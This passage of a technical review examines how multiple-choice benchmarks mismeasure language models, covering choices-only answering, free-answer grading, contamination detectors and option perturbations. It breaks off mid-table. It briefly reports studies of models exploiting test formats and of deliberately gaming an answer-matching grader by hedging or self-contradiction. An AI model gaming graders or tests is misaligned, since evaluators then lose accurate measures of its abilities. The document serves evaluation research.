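Researchers disagree about how to interpret a model's ability to work out the hidden question. Balepur and colleagues consider this skill at least as demanding as the one the item tests, and compare it to students making informed guesses from partial knowledge. Chandak and colleagues argue that any choices-only accuracy above chance casts doubt on whether the score measures question answering, since the model hasn't been shown the question.

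Two studies of medical exams offer further explanations for much the same behaviour. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that three models typically scored 40–50% from the options alone, and attributed this to superficial cues such as style and shared words. *From Small to Large* (2026) asked 12 current models to reconstruct the hidden questions. The strongest recovered about 25%, which the study treats as a sign that the models already know the benchmarks. Reconstruction rates also rose with multiple-choice accuracy, but that would happen whether the better models had memorised more items or knew more medicine. Repeating the test on newly written, unpublished items would help to distinguish between these explanations.

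Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim about the model is specific. A model can only infer that a set of options is about recycling if it knows something about recycling, so the inference does little to weaken a claim about subject knowledge. It is a bigger problem for a claim that the model can answer people's questions, because people rarely supply four possible answers.

A model that can answer without the stem may still use the stem when it has one. On ARC and MMLU, models did much better with the full item than with the options alone, so they can't have relied on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, the two scores were close for GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R when they answered without reasoning, so the options could account for most of their full-item score.

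### Ask for the answer without options

Withholding the options avoids the dispute, because the model has no answers to work back from. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) has the most extensive comparison, which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and several mathematics tests. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

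Some of these benchmarks began as multiple choice. From those, the researchers dropped questions that mention the options, with phrases such as "Which of the following", and questions written as unfinished sentences. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Other benchmarks began with free-form answers, and most of their distractors came from wrong answers that models had given.

The formats differ in what the model sees and when it can reason:

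| Format | What the model sees | When it can reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | Stem and options together | With the options in view |
| Free answer | Stem only | Without options |
| Options only | Options only | With the options in view |
| Two-stage, letter only | Stem first, options later | Only before the options appear |
| Two-stage, more reasoning | Stem first, options later | Before and after the options appear |

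Most reasoning models can't answer with a bare letter, so they took the second kind of two-stage test and ordinary models took the first.

Options helped most when models saw them before they finished reasoning. Raman and colleagues found that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher on ordinary multiple choice than on free answers. (The gap was 20 to 30 points in an earlier version of the study, with 25 models.) The researchers also found that multiple choice remained a good proxy for free-answer performance when models saw the options only after reasoning.

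#### An index of what the options add

Some of the gap is plain luck, which the formula behind the correction for guessing can estimate. Let A_FT be accuracy on free answers and A_MC accuracy with options. If A_FT is the share of answers that a model knows, its expected multiple-choice score is

A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = 1/k + A_FT(k − 1)/k

with k options. The index E is the accuracy beyond that:

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

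For a model that scores 85% with four options and 60% without them, E = (0.85 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15 points. Out of 100 items, the model misses 40 when it has to answer without options. Blind guessing among the four options would recover 10 of those, and the model recovers a net 25, which is 15 more than guessing.

The higher a model's free-answer score, the lower its maximum E. Because A_MC can't exceed 100%, E can't exceed (1 − A_FT)(k − 1)/k, which is 30 points for this model. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% on free answers, so with four options its E could be at most 17 points. Ranking models by E can therefore mislead, since a strong model can have a low E just because it has little left to gain.

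The two accuracies also hide which items changed. The same 85% and 60% could come from these counts:

| | Free answer right | Free answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 57 | 28 |
| Wrong with options | 3 | 12 |

The 28 items in the top right are the ones to read. With these counts, the standard error of E is about 4 points on 100 items and 1.3 points on 1,000.

Raman and colleagues also asked how much of the gain requires the stem and options together. They subtracted choices-only accuracy, A_O, and used a more generous score, A_S, which counts an item as right if the model got it right either as a free answer or in the two-stage format:

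E_QMC = (A_MC − A_O) − (A_S − 1/k).

With A_MC = 85%, A_O = 35%, A_S = 65% and four options, this comes to 50 − 40 = 10 points. The index is probably too low, because it subtracts everything a model gains from the options alone, including gains on items it could have answered from the stem. Even so, it was positive for all but one of the models tested this way.

The generous score was necessary because some models often answered correctly and then chose the wrong letter. The rate of this error ranged from under 1% for Llama 3 8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5 32B. An evaluator who uses the two-stage format should check this rate first.

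#### Replacing an option with NOTA

In another arm of the study, NOTA replaced one option in every item. It replaced the key in 1/k of the items and a distractor in the others, so a model that always chose NOTA would score exactly at chance.

When shown only the options, reasoning models chose "none of the above" 56% of the time and other models chose it 30% of the time, although it was correct for 25% of the items. In their traces, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question. Their lead on the options-only test fell from 12.6 points to 5.3, which suggests that much of the lead had depended on the correct answer being among the options.

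Models that had first reasoned from the stem used NOTA more selectively, but many still missed it when it was correct. When NOTA was correct, DeepSeek R1 70B chose it 58% of the time and a wrong option the other 42%. It chose NOTA only 6% of the time when another option was correct.

### Other reasons for a gap

A positive E shows that the options help the model, but not that the model exploited a flaw in the test, because three other causes can produce the same value.

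#### Strict grading

Raman and colleagues graded free answers with code that compares numbers and algebraic expressions. The code doesn't handle synonyms, so "heart attack" wouldn't match "myocardial infarction". If a grader like this marks one in ten correct answers wrong, a measured score of 60% means the true score is 66.7%, and E in the example falls from 15 points to 10.

Wrong reference answers have a similar effect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts regraded six benchmarks and found incorrect solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all of them. The published scores substantially understated what the models could do. A wrong key lowers multiple-choice scores too, but a model may still choose the keyed option when its own answer isn't listed.

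#### Stems that need their options

The desert item, for example, begins "A desert environment is", which has many true completions, including "home to few plants". Only the list of options shows that the writer wanted a description of the climate. Technical questions can have the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics question about metal fatigue in which the solver has to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. Answer options would probably have shown which convention to use.

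Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a unique answer and were specific enough to answer without options. This removed more than half of their data, although 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions remained. The filtered set leaned towards science and mathematics. Any comparison has to use the same filtered questions with and without options, and its result applies only to questions that meet these criteria.

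#### Elimination and checking

Suppose a problem asks for a whole number x with x³ − 2x = 21. A model can try each option and find that 3 works, since 27 − 6 = 21. Checking the options this way is real mathematics, though it is easier than finding 3 unaided. The options can also reveal a mistake, because a model that gets 4 can try again when 4 isn't listed. Chandak and colleagues saw this in every model they tested. The models usually worked out an answer without using the options first, then tried again or went through the options if their answer was missing. This made their replies longer, so some of the advantage of having options comes from doing more work.

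Other models pick the option closest to the answer they calculated. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) gave three leading models the same calculations as multiple-choice questions and as programs to write, accepting any result within 5% of the reference. Even without the items that had faulty answer keys, multiple-choice scores corrected for chance were still 12 to 27 points higher than program scores. When the program was far off, the model often reached the same wrong value in the multiple-choice version and then selected the nearest option, sometimes after stating that its own value wasn't listed.

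Raman and colleagues looked at items that a model got right with options and wrong without. They could attribute about 23% of these to picking the option nearest the model's own answer for reasoning models, but 86% for Gemma 3 12B. Reading a sample of the 28 rescued items in the example would show whether a particular model was checking its work or picking the nearest option.

### Grade free answers

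Free answers are informative only if they are graded accurately. Human grading is slow, and exact text comparison rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In answer matching, a second language model receives the question, the free answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging an answer without a reference, because the grader doesn't have to solve the problem.

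Chandak and colleagues first tested it on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where software can check the answers. They measured agreement item by item with Scott's π, a close relative of Cohen's κ:

| Way of grading Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with the software (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
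| Each option judged separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option, given only the stem | 0.07 |

A tiny model with the reference answer graded better than a very large one without it. Judging each option separately gave nearly the same overall accuracy as answer matching, about 50% compared with 52%, but agreement between the two methods was only π = 0.43. They often marked different items correct, so one format can't replace the other just because their averages are similar.

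Human graders assessed 800 replies on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and recent matchers agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Because the graders also compared each reply with the reference answer, this result shows that models can match answers, but not whether the references are right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* closely reviewed a set of physics questions and found that 16 of 99 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible, errors that even a perfect matcher would repeat.

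Models might also produce answers that fool a matcher. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told models to write at length, hedge by giving several answers or contradict themselves, and found that matching was generally robust. Correct-or-incorrect grading was more robust than partial credit.

#### Two graders for medical answers

In ReMedQA, Cocchieri and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the final sentence of each question so that the question could be answered without options, and drop the questions that couldn't be converted. This kept 1,259 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, which is drawn from the US medical licensing exam. Rewriting keeps many more questions than filtering does, but it risks changing their meaning.

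To grade a free answer, Qwen3-32B first matches it to one of the original options or reports no clear match. If there is no clear match, a second model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether the answer is correct anyway.

On 300 sampled answers, human readers agreed with the first step 95.5% of the time. A medical specialist reviewed 200 of the second step's decisions and found about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest wrong. No more than 10% of answers in any dataset reached the second step, so its errors affect at most about 2% of all answers, and the first step's errors affect roughly another 4%.

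The grading error is small for most purposes, but not for measuring the effect of showing options. GPT-5-mini scored 85.8% on free answers and about 90% on standard multiple choice. If most of the grading errors were correct answers marked wrong, they could account for the entire gap.

Cocchieri and colleagues also combined the free answer with six multiple-choice versions of each item, such as one without letters and one with "none of the above" (NOTA) in place of the key. GPT-5-mini averaged 84.4% across the seven versions but got all seven right on only 58.0% of the items. Much of that drop comes from the NOTA version. The model scored 64.1% on it, and no model can get all seven right more often than it gets the hardest one right.

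### Effects on rankings

Lower scores matter less if every model drops by the same amount, and in some studies the drops are nearly equal. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of answers from six chatbots and found the same ranking in both formats, with a gap of about 15% for GPT-5. On *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test about tutoring videos, two models lost 12.1 and 11.7 points without options and kept the same pattern of strengths.

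Rankings changed more when Chandak and colleagues compared 17 models. Several models built for chat, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to answer without seeing the options, while some downloadable models with good multiple-choice scores fell sharply. The larger change may be partly because a group of 17 has more models with similar scores, which can easily swap places, than a group of six.

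The evidence on small models conflicts. In *From Small to Large*, withholding the options widened the gap between small models and larger ones from the same provider from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and the gap grew in all six pairs. In ReMedQA, small models often did better without options. For example, Llama3-Med42-8B scored 72% on free answers and about 65% on standard multiple choice. Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that distractors mislead weak models. Alternatively, their grader may have inflated the free-answer scores, because it was given the options when it interpreted each answer and could have matched a vague reply to the key. Having people grade a sample of the small models' answers without seeing the options would test this.

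## Check whether the items were in the training data

A model that picks the key without seeing the stem may have worked it out from the options, or it may remember the item. Memory could also explain why a model does better on some items than its θ predicts. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behaviour or on the web.

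Distractors can help show whether an item was in the training data. A right answer to the desert item is weak evidence of memory, because anyone who knows about deserts should choose "arid and parched". But knowledge of deserts isn't enough to work out that the last option was "dry, damp, and lush". The item writer chose that wording and position, so a model that can reproduce them was probably trained on the item or a copy of it.

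### Ask for a missing distractor

Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, turned this idea into a test called TS-Guessing (testset slot guessing). The evaluator hides one wrong option, shows the model the rest of the item and asks for the hidden text. An exact match counts as a sign of memorisation.

Some distractors are easy to guess, though. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, a model may well supply 40. Balepur and colleagues quote an item with the options "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong", "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong", and anyone who sees three of them can write the fourth. Evaluators should therefore compare the rate of exact matches with the rate on items that the model can't have seen.

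Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had such items because they had just generated them from textbooks on machine learning and finance. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the new items and on three existing sets: the machine-learning questions in MMLU-Pro and two finance benchmarks, xFinBench and BizBench. They kept only items whose options were numbers, formulas or at most five words long, so that they could reasonably ask for an exact match. The models saw the stem and the options before the hidden one.

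All three models guessed the hidden distractor much more often on the existing benchmarks than on the new items. Islam and colleagues attribute the few correct guesses on the new items to patterns in the options.

This is decent evidence that current models have seen some of the older items, but the two groups differ in more than age. If the older benchmarks have more options that are evenly spaced numbers, models will guess more of them without having seen them. A later OpenAI model might also produce the same distractors that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro, even if it never saw them. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new items, which should have helped it on those. A closer control would use new items that match the old ones in subject, format and authorship.

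#### A test without a control

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 513 MMLU items, nine from each subject, without new items for comparison. In one task, they hid a wrong option and told the model which option was correct. In another, they hid a long word in the stem.

| Model | Hidden option, exact match | Hidden option, at least half the words | Hidden word in the stem |
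|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |

They counted an item as contaminated if the model recovered half the words of the option or the missing word in the stem, and report an average contamination rate of 72.5%. That rule is far too lenient, because language models learn by predicting words from context and can often fill a gap in a sentence they have never seen. Options in the same item also tend to share words. For example, a guess of "dry and cold" contains half the words of "dry, damp, and lush". The exact matches, 14.2% on average, are more informative, but without a control there is no way to tell how many were lucky or easy guesses.

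A formatting problem seems a much more likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1's strange results than Reddy and Karmakar's conclusion that the model has stored what the distractors are about but not their wording. R1 had no exact match in 1,026 attempts, while DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, had many. In another of their experiments, R1 scored 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions, barely above guessing. If its replies contained extra text, every exact comparison would fail, and a long reply would contain more of the hidden option's words by chance. Reading twenty of the replies would probably show whether this happened.

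#### Leaks that leave no exact wording

A model that fails the test may still have seen the item in another form. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that developers can remove the original questions from the training data but leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic examples based on those questions. Any of these could help a model choose the key without teaching it the distractors.

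Some researchers therefore combine several tests. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) screened 14 models on four benchmarks with TS-Guessing and two other methods. One measures the probability the model gives to an item's least expected words, and the other tests whether the model gives a higher probability to the questions in the benchmark's original order than in other orders. The question-order test flagged OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA.

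### Compare the published order with the others

The order of the options within an item can serve the same purpose. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, proposed this procedure:

1. Write out the item with its options in every possible order. Four options have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders.
2. Compute the log-probability that the model gives to each version of the text.
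3. Flag the item if the published order has the highest log-probability.

If a model has never seen an item and has no reason to prefer any order, it ranks the published order first in 1 of 24 cases, or about 4%. On 1,000 such items, the test should flag about 42, with a standard error of 6, so a count above 54 is unlikely to be due to chance. Flags on single items are less reliable. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items leaked and the test flags them all. The other 900 add about 38 false flags, so more than a quarter of the flags are wrong.

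The 4% baseline (1/24) is too low for some benchmarks. Test writers usually list numbers from smallest to largest and put "all of the above" last, and a model may assign those orders a higher probability even on an item it has never seen. New items that follow the same conventions give a better baseline.

A developer may also have shuffled the options before training. Ni and colleagues have a second version of the test for this case, which flags an item if one of the 24 orders has a much higher log-probability than the rest. They ranked 35 downloadable models on four benchmarks and found the most leakage in the Qwen family. Those models are well out of date, and the test is hard to repeat on the strongest current ones because their providers often withhold log-probabilities or return only a few.

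A detector is easiest to check when the evaluator has leaked the items on purpose. In *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) gave models extra training on MMLU and HellaSwag items and then compared three kinds of test: the order test, one that cuts the question short to see whether the model still answers correctly, and one based on n-grams (short runs of words). They scored each by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that were leaked) and recall (the share of leaked items that were flagged). The n-gram test had the highest F1 throughout, and a faster variant of the order test came close.

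### Treat choices-only success as a sign of a leak

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, go further and argue that contamination is the main reason models can answer without the stem. They tested 17 downloadable models with 4 to 72 billion parameters on six benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, OpenBookQA, HellaSwag and two Chinese exam collections, CMMLU and C-Eval. They left out chat models, which may refuse to answer when there is no question.

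Most of the models beat chance when given only the options. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four of the benchmarks, and InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% on HellaSwag, compared with 89.2% with the full items. On algebra and logic questions, where the options are often numbers or "true" and "false", all the models stayed close to chance.

Cao and colleagues also stress that almost every model kept more than half of its normal MMLU score without the question, but a model with a low normal score could do this by guessing blindly. LLaMA-2-7B scored about 43% on the full items, and blind guessing would give it 25%, which is 59% of that score.

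Two patterns made the researchers suspect that test items had leaked into the training data. When given only the options, the LLaMA-3 models did relatively better on English benchmarks than on Chinese ones. MiniCPM-3-4B also beat LLaMA-3-70B on CMMLU when both were given only the options, though it scored well below LLaMA-3-70B on the full items. Leaked Chinese exams could explain this, but so could greater familiarity with Chinese and with how Chinese exam writers phrase their options.

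#### Shuffle the options, then swap the distractors

Shuffling the options hardly changed the results. On ARC, average choices-only accuracy fell from 38.37% to 38.19%. The models were therefore not relying on a bias towards one letter or on memorised answer letters.

Swapping the distractors had a large effect. Cao and colleagues kept each key and replaced the three distractors with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. These are the results for Qwen2-72B, where the last column shows how much of its lead over the 25% chance level survived:

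| Benchmark | Original distractors | Swapped distractors | Lead that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.8% | 35.3% | 43% |
| C-Eval | 53.2% | 32.5% | 27% |
| CMMLU | 43.9% | 30.7% | 30% |

If the model simply found the keys more familiar or better written than wrong options in general, it should have done about as well after the swap. Such a preference explains at most part of its success. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised particular sets of options along with their answers.

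But the swap also removes the clues that let a model infer the missing question. If "arid and parched" appears next to wrong answers about volcanoes, tides and fossils, for example, the options no longer suggest a question about a dry place. Accuracy should then fall even for a model that has never seen the item, so the experiment can't separate memory from inference.

#### Train on the test and keep a control group

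In the next experiments, Cao and colleagues took base models that scored close to chance without the question and deliberately trained them on growing numbers of test items. Choices-only accuracy rose with the number of leaked items, with correlations of 0.94 on MMLU, 0.99 on CMMLU and 0.93 on HellaSwag. So contamination can produce high choices-only accuracy, but other causes could have produced the same scores in the 17 released models.

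They also checked whether the training had taught the models memorised answers or a general trick. They picked 30 subjects from a benchmark, trained a model on the items from 15 of them and tested it on both halves without the questions:

| Model and benchmark | Trained subjects, before and after | Untrained subjects, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |
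| LLaMA-3-8B, CMMLU | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |

The best evidence in the paper is the comparison between items the model had trained on and items it had not, because both groups come from the same benchmark. Most of the gain appeared on the items it had trained on, so the model had memorised them.

The 8.8-point rise on the untrained MMLU subjects is more than a quarter of the gain on the trained ones, so the model must have learned something that carries over to unseen items, such as how MMLU's writers phrase a correct answer. The model reached 36.5%, close to the 39% scored by the options-only classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained, so a model can apparently reach the high thirties on MMLU from cues alone.

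#### The OPD detector

Cao and colleagues used these results to build a detector called OPD. It shuffles an item's options four times, asks the model for the answer each time without showing the question, and flags the item as leaked if the model picks the correct option at least T times.

To test it, they trained LLaMA-2-7B on 5,000 HellaSwag items and mixed these with 5,000 MMLU items that they treated as clean. With T = 2, OPD had a recall of 84.7% and a precision of 76.4%. It therefore flagged 4,235 of the leaked items, but also about 1,308 clean items, or 26% of the clean set.

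A model that guesses blindly would do the same. Its chance of hitting the key at least twice in four tries is

1 − (3/4)⁴ − 4 × (1/4) × (3/4)³ = 26%.

The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table. The last two columns show precision when half of the items have leaked, as in the test, and when only a tenth have.

| Threshold | Leaked items flagged | Clean items flagged | Expected from blind guessing | Precision, half leaked | Precision, a tenth leaked |
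|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 85% | 26% | 26% | 76% | 26% |
| T = 3 | 77% | 16% | 5% | 83% | 35% |
| T = 4 | 58% | 5% | 0.4% | 92% | 56% |

At T = 2, the setting that Cao and colleagues recommend for its F1, a benchmark with no leaked items would still have about a quarter of its items flagged. If a tenth of the items had leaked, roughly three in four flags would be wrong. Raising T helps, but four shuffles provide less evidence than four independent guesses would, because the model seems to pick the same option on some clean items however the options are ordered.

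The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Every leaked item came from HellaSwag and every clean one from MMLU, and HellaSwag is much easier to answer from the options alone, even for a classifier that has not seen the items. A model that had learned to recognise HellaSwag's machine-written distractors would be flagged on many HellaSwag items outside its training data, but the test included no such items, so it would miss these errors. Leaking half of HellaSwag and using the other half as the clean set would be a much fairer trial. The experiment with 15 trained and 15 untrained subjects already had that design.

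Cao and colleagues ran the order test of Ni and colleagues on the same 10,000 items, and it did badly. Its first version flagged 4% of the leaked items, no more than chance, and 12% of the clean ones. The 12% might come from MMLU items whose options have a natural order, or from items that were in LLaMA-2's training data before the experiment. The failure on leaked items is harder to explain, since the model had been trained on them three times. Perhaps the training and test text had different formats. The order test did well in the simulations by Hidayat and colleagues, so this one result isn't a good reason to abandon it.

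#### Pruned benchmarks

Cao and colleagues then used OPD to remove items that the 17 models could answer without the question, and tested the same models on the remaining items. On HellaSwag, scores fell by 22.8 points on average, with drops ranging from 2.8 points for LLaMA-2-7B to 45.3 for Qwen2-7B.

Removing the items a model can answer from the options alone can lower its score even if nothing had leaked. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 items right and can answer 30 of the 100 from the options alone. It will get nearly all of those 30 right when it also sees the question, say 28. Removing them leaves 42 right out of 70, or 60%, a drop of ten points that occurs only because the model was good at the removed items. To avoid this, an evaluator can use one set of models to choose which items to remove and another to measure the effect. Even then, a lower score shows only that the remaining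 items are harder, not that the removed ones had leaked.

### Search the web for the items

BenchMarker, the toolkit for finding faulty items, looks for the items online instead of testing the model. It searches Google for the stem and the key, and GPT-5 judges whether both appear on one of the pages found, word for word or nearly so. BenchMarker adapts this method from *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023). Balepur and colleagues found 45% of the sampled MMLU items online, 47% of TruthfulQA, 39% of ARC, 24% of the SAT questions and 17% of AQuA. The figure was at most 6% for each of the other seven benchmarks.

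Items from student exams often turn up on flashcard and tutoring sites, which probably explains most of this pattern. The 2023 report found little leakage (1.1%) in Winogrande, whose makers wrote the items from scratch.

A positive result from the search is fairly reliable. When people looked for 229 items on four search engines, they confirmed 86% of BenchMarker's finds. But BenchMarker found only about 56% of the items that people found, and by a rough count more than a third of the items it had marked as clean were online. The true figure for MMLU is therefore probably above 45%.

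The results depend heavily on the search method. Reddy and Karmakar searched for 513 MMLU items with another service, Tavily, and counted 13.8% as contaminated. They counted an item only if the exact text of the answer appeared in short extracts from the top five results. In trials by Balepur and colleagues, Tavily's results matched human judgments much less well than Google's did (κ = 0.20 versus 0.44). Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that leaks add about four points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated items and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring it.

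#### Online is not the same as memorised

An item can be on the web without being in a model's training data. Balepur and colleagues also searched six open training collections for the exact stems, and the results agreed with people's web searches barely better than chance (κ of at most 0.08). They take this as a reason to prefer the web search, but it also suggests that an item's presence on the web today only roughly indicates whether a particular model was trained on it.

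The judge isn't given the distractors, so it counts a flashcard with a question and its answer as a match, even though a student who learned the fact from that card would know it. A model trained on such a card might answer the item correctly and still fail every test based on the wrong options.

On MMLU, the ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 0.85 on items found online and 0.75 on the others. Memorisation would produce such a gap, but so would a difference in difficulty. Imagine a benchmark with 500 easy items and 500 hard ones, and models that remember none of them:

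| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found online | 350 | 100 | 450 |
| Not found | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 70% | 79.5% |

Accuracy on the items found online is (350 × 0.89 + 100 × 0.70)/450 = 85%. On the rest it is (150 × 0.89 + 400 × 0.70)/550 = 75%. These invented numbers reproduce MMLU's gap, and its 45% found online, without any memorisation. Popular questions might be easier, since basic facts appear on more flashcards and many other pages explain them. A question about a long legal case is harder both to answer and to find with a search engine.

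The results on the other benchmarks don't support a simple explanation based on memorisation. On TruthfulQA, where the search found the largest share of items, accuracy was slightly lower on the items found online than on the rest (0.76 versus 0.78). Accuracy was lower on the items found online for eight of the 12 benchmarks. The four exceptions were MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and SocialIQA, and the last two had almost no items online.

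Many of the "not found" items are also online, which makes the two groups more alike, so search errors could be hiding a real effect. Still, when Balepur and colleagues removed every item found online, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.0%, about the same as when they removed items at random, and the ten models kept their ranking.

Scores from students would help tell the two explanations apart. If students also do ten points better on the MMLU items found online, those items are probably just easier. A much larger gap for one model than for others of similar ability would also be suspicious.

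### Set an exam on an invented organ

Another approach is to write an exam that nobody could have studied for. *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) does this with an invented organ called the Glianorex. A doctor wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and used it to write questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models wrote 488 questions in total and translated them into French.

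The tested models had no access to the textbooks but still averaged 63.8% on the four-option questions. Two doctors who tried 100 of the English questions each scored 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Correcting for guessing lowers the score from 63.8% to 52%, which would mean the models knew the answers to about half of the questions, even though the questions are about an organ that doesn't exist. The models were clearly not guessing blindly.

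Further tests on DeepSeek-V3 suggest how it chose its answers. It scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% on the options alone, so nearly half of its lead over chance didn't depend on the stem. Asking it to reason first made almost no difference (70.3%). Option length didn't explain its choices. Its written reasoning sometimes used made-up facts about the organ, sometimes facts about real autoimmune diseases, and sometimes exam technique, such as, in one case, the idea that highly specific answers are often correct when the other choices are generic.

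Applying what is true of real diseases takes medical knowledge, and a doctor might reason the same way about an unfamiliar condition. But if that were the main way to find the correct answer, the two doctors should have beaten chance too. They told the researchers that the questions were full of invented terms and mostly asked for recall, so they guessed. With only two doctors and 100 questions, a small advantage could easily have gone unnoticed, though not one of 35 points.

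The results may exaggerate how well models do on exams written by people, because language models wrote every question and may phrase correct answers in ways that other language models recognise. Griot and colleagues used two different models as writers to avoid depending on one model's habits, but the two models may share some habits. Models that did better on a real medical exam also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions (R² = 0.60). Griot and colleagues suggest that progress on medical benchmarks may partly reflect better pattern recognition, but a general improvement in reading and reasoning would produce the same correlation.

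Choices-only success on the Glianorex exam could be mistaken for evidence of a leak. If DeepSeek-V3 picked the same option regardless of their order, OPD would flag about 47% of the items as leaked. If its four tries were independent, OPD at T = 2 would flag 63%. An evaluator using choices-only accuracy to look for leaks therefore needs new items by the same kind of writer, and should count only the amount by which accuracy on the suspect items exceeds accuracy on the new ones.

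## Change the options and see whether the answer survives

An evaluator can also keep the stem and change the options. A model that chose "arid and parched" because it knows about deserts should still choose those words when they move to another position or stand next to different distractors. If they disappear, it should notice. These are the usual alterations, applied to the desert item:

| Alteration | Example | What it tests |
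|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the options | "arid and parched" moves from C to A | Dependence on position |
| Swap in irrelevant distractors | "a sedimentary rock" replaces "lush and tropical" | Dependence on the original set of options |
| Replace the key with NOTA | "none of the other answers" replaces "arid and parched" | Dependence on recognising the key |
| Lengthen the list | Dozens of other landscapes join the four options | Dependence on having few rivals to reject |

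All of these can also make an item easier or harder for a model that understands the subject, so a change in accuracy has several possible causes.

### Shuffle the options

Average accuracy can hide the effect of option position. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the four positions, a model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and picks A on the other 40 scores about 70% both before and after a shuffle, although many of its individual answers change.

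Rotating the options gives a clearer result. The evaluator writes four versions of each item, so that every option appears once in every position, and compares the model's choices:

- If it picks the key in all four versions, it is choosing by content. The reason could still be knowledge, a cue in the wording or memory of the answer.
- If it picks the same letter every time, it is choosing by position and gets one version right.
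- If it picks the same distractor every time, the cause may be a misconception or a wrong answer key.
- If its choices follow no pattern, it is probably guessing.

The model in the example would get 60 items right four times and 40 items right once.

Cocchieri and colleagues instead moved every correct answer to D, the option that was least often correct in their medical exams. This exposes a bias against D but inflates the score of a model that prefers D.

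Shuffling the answer options often changes accuracy by so little that the change could be noise. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) shuffled the options of 175 five-option medical questions from NEJM, an image benchmark. Clinicians had agreed that each question required the image. Shuffling lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0% without the image and raised it from 66.3% to 70.9% with the image. Gu and colleagues attribute the fall to reliance on the order of the options and suggest that the rise may be random variation. But the fall is ten questions and the rise is eight, so if the rise could be random, the fall could be too.

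The prompt can also make a model favour a letter. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) noticed that models tended to choose the letter used in a sample answer, which an earlier version of their benchmark had included. After they removed the sample and restricted replies to the permitted letters, the average score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, rose from 16.8% to 55.8%.

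They made both changes at once, so the letter preference may explain only part of the gain. Qwen3.5-9B scored 2.4% on one English exam with the old prompt and 78.5% with the new one. A model that always picked the same letter would have scored about 20%, so most of Qwen's old replies were probably unreadable rather than biased toward one letter.

### Swap in irrelevant distractors

Gu and colleagues also replaced the distractors of the same 175 questions, one to four at a time, with options from other questions in the benchmark. The key stayed. These are GPT-5's scores:

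| Distractors replaced | Without the image | With the image |
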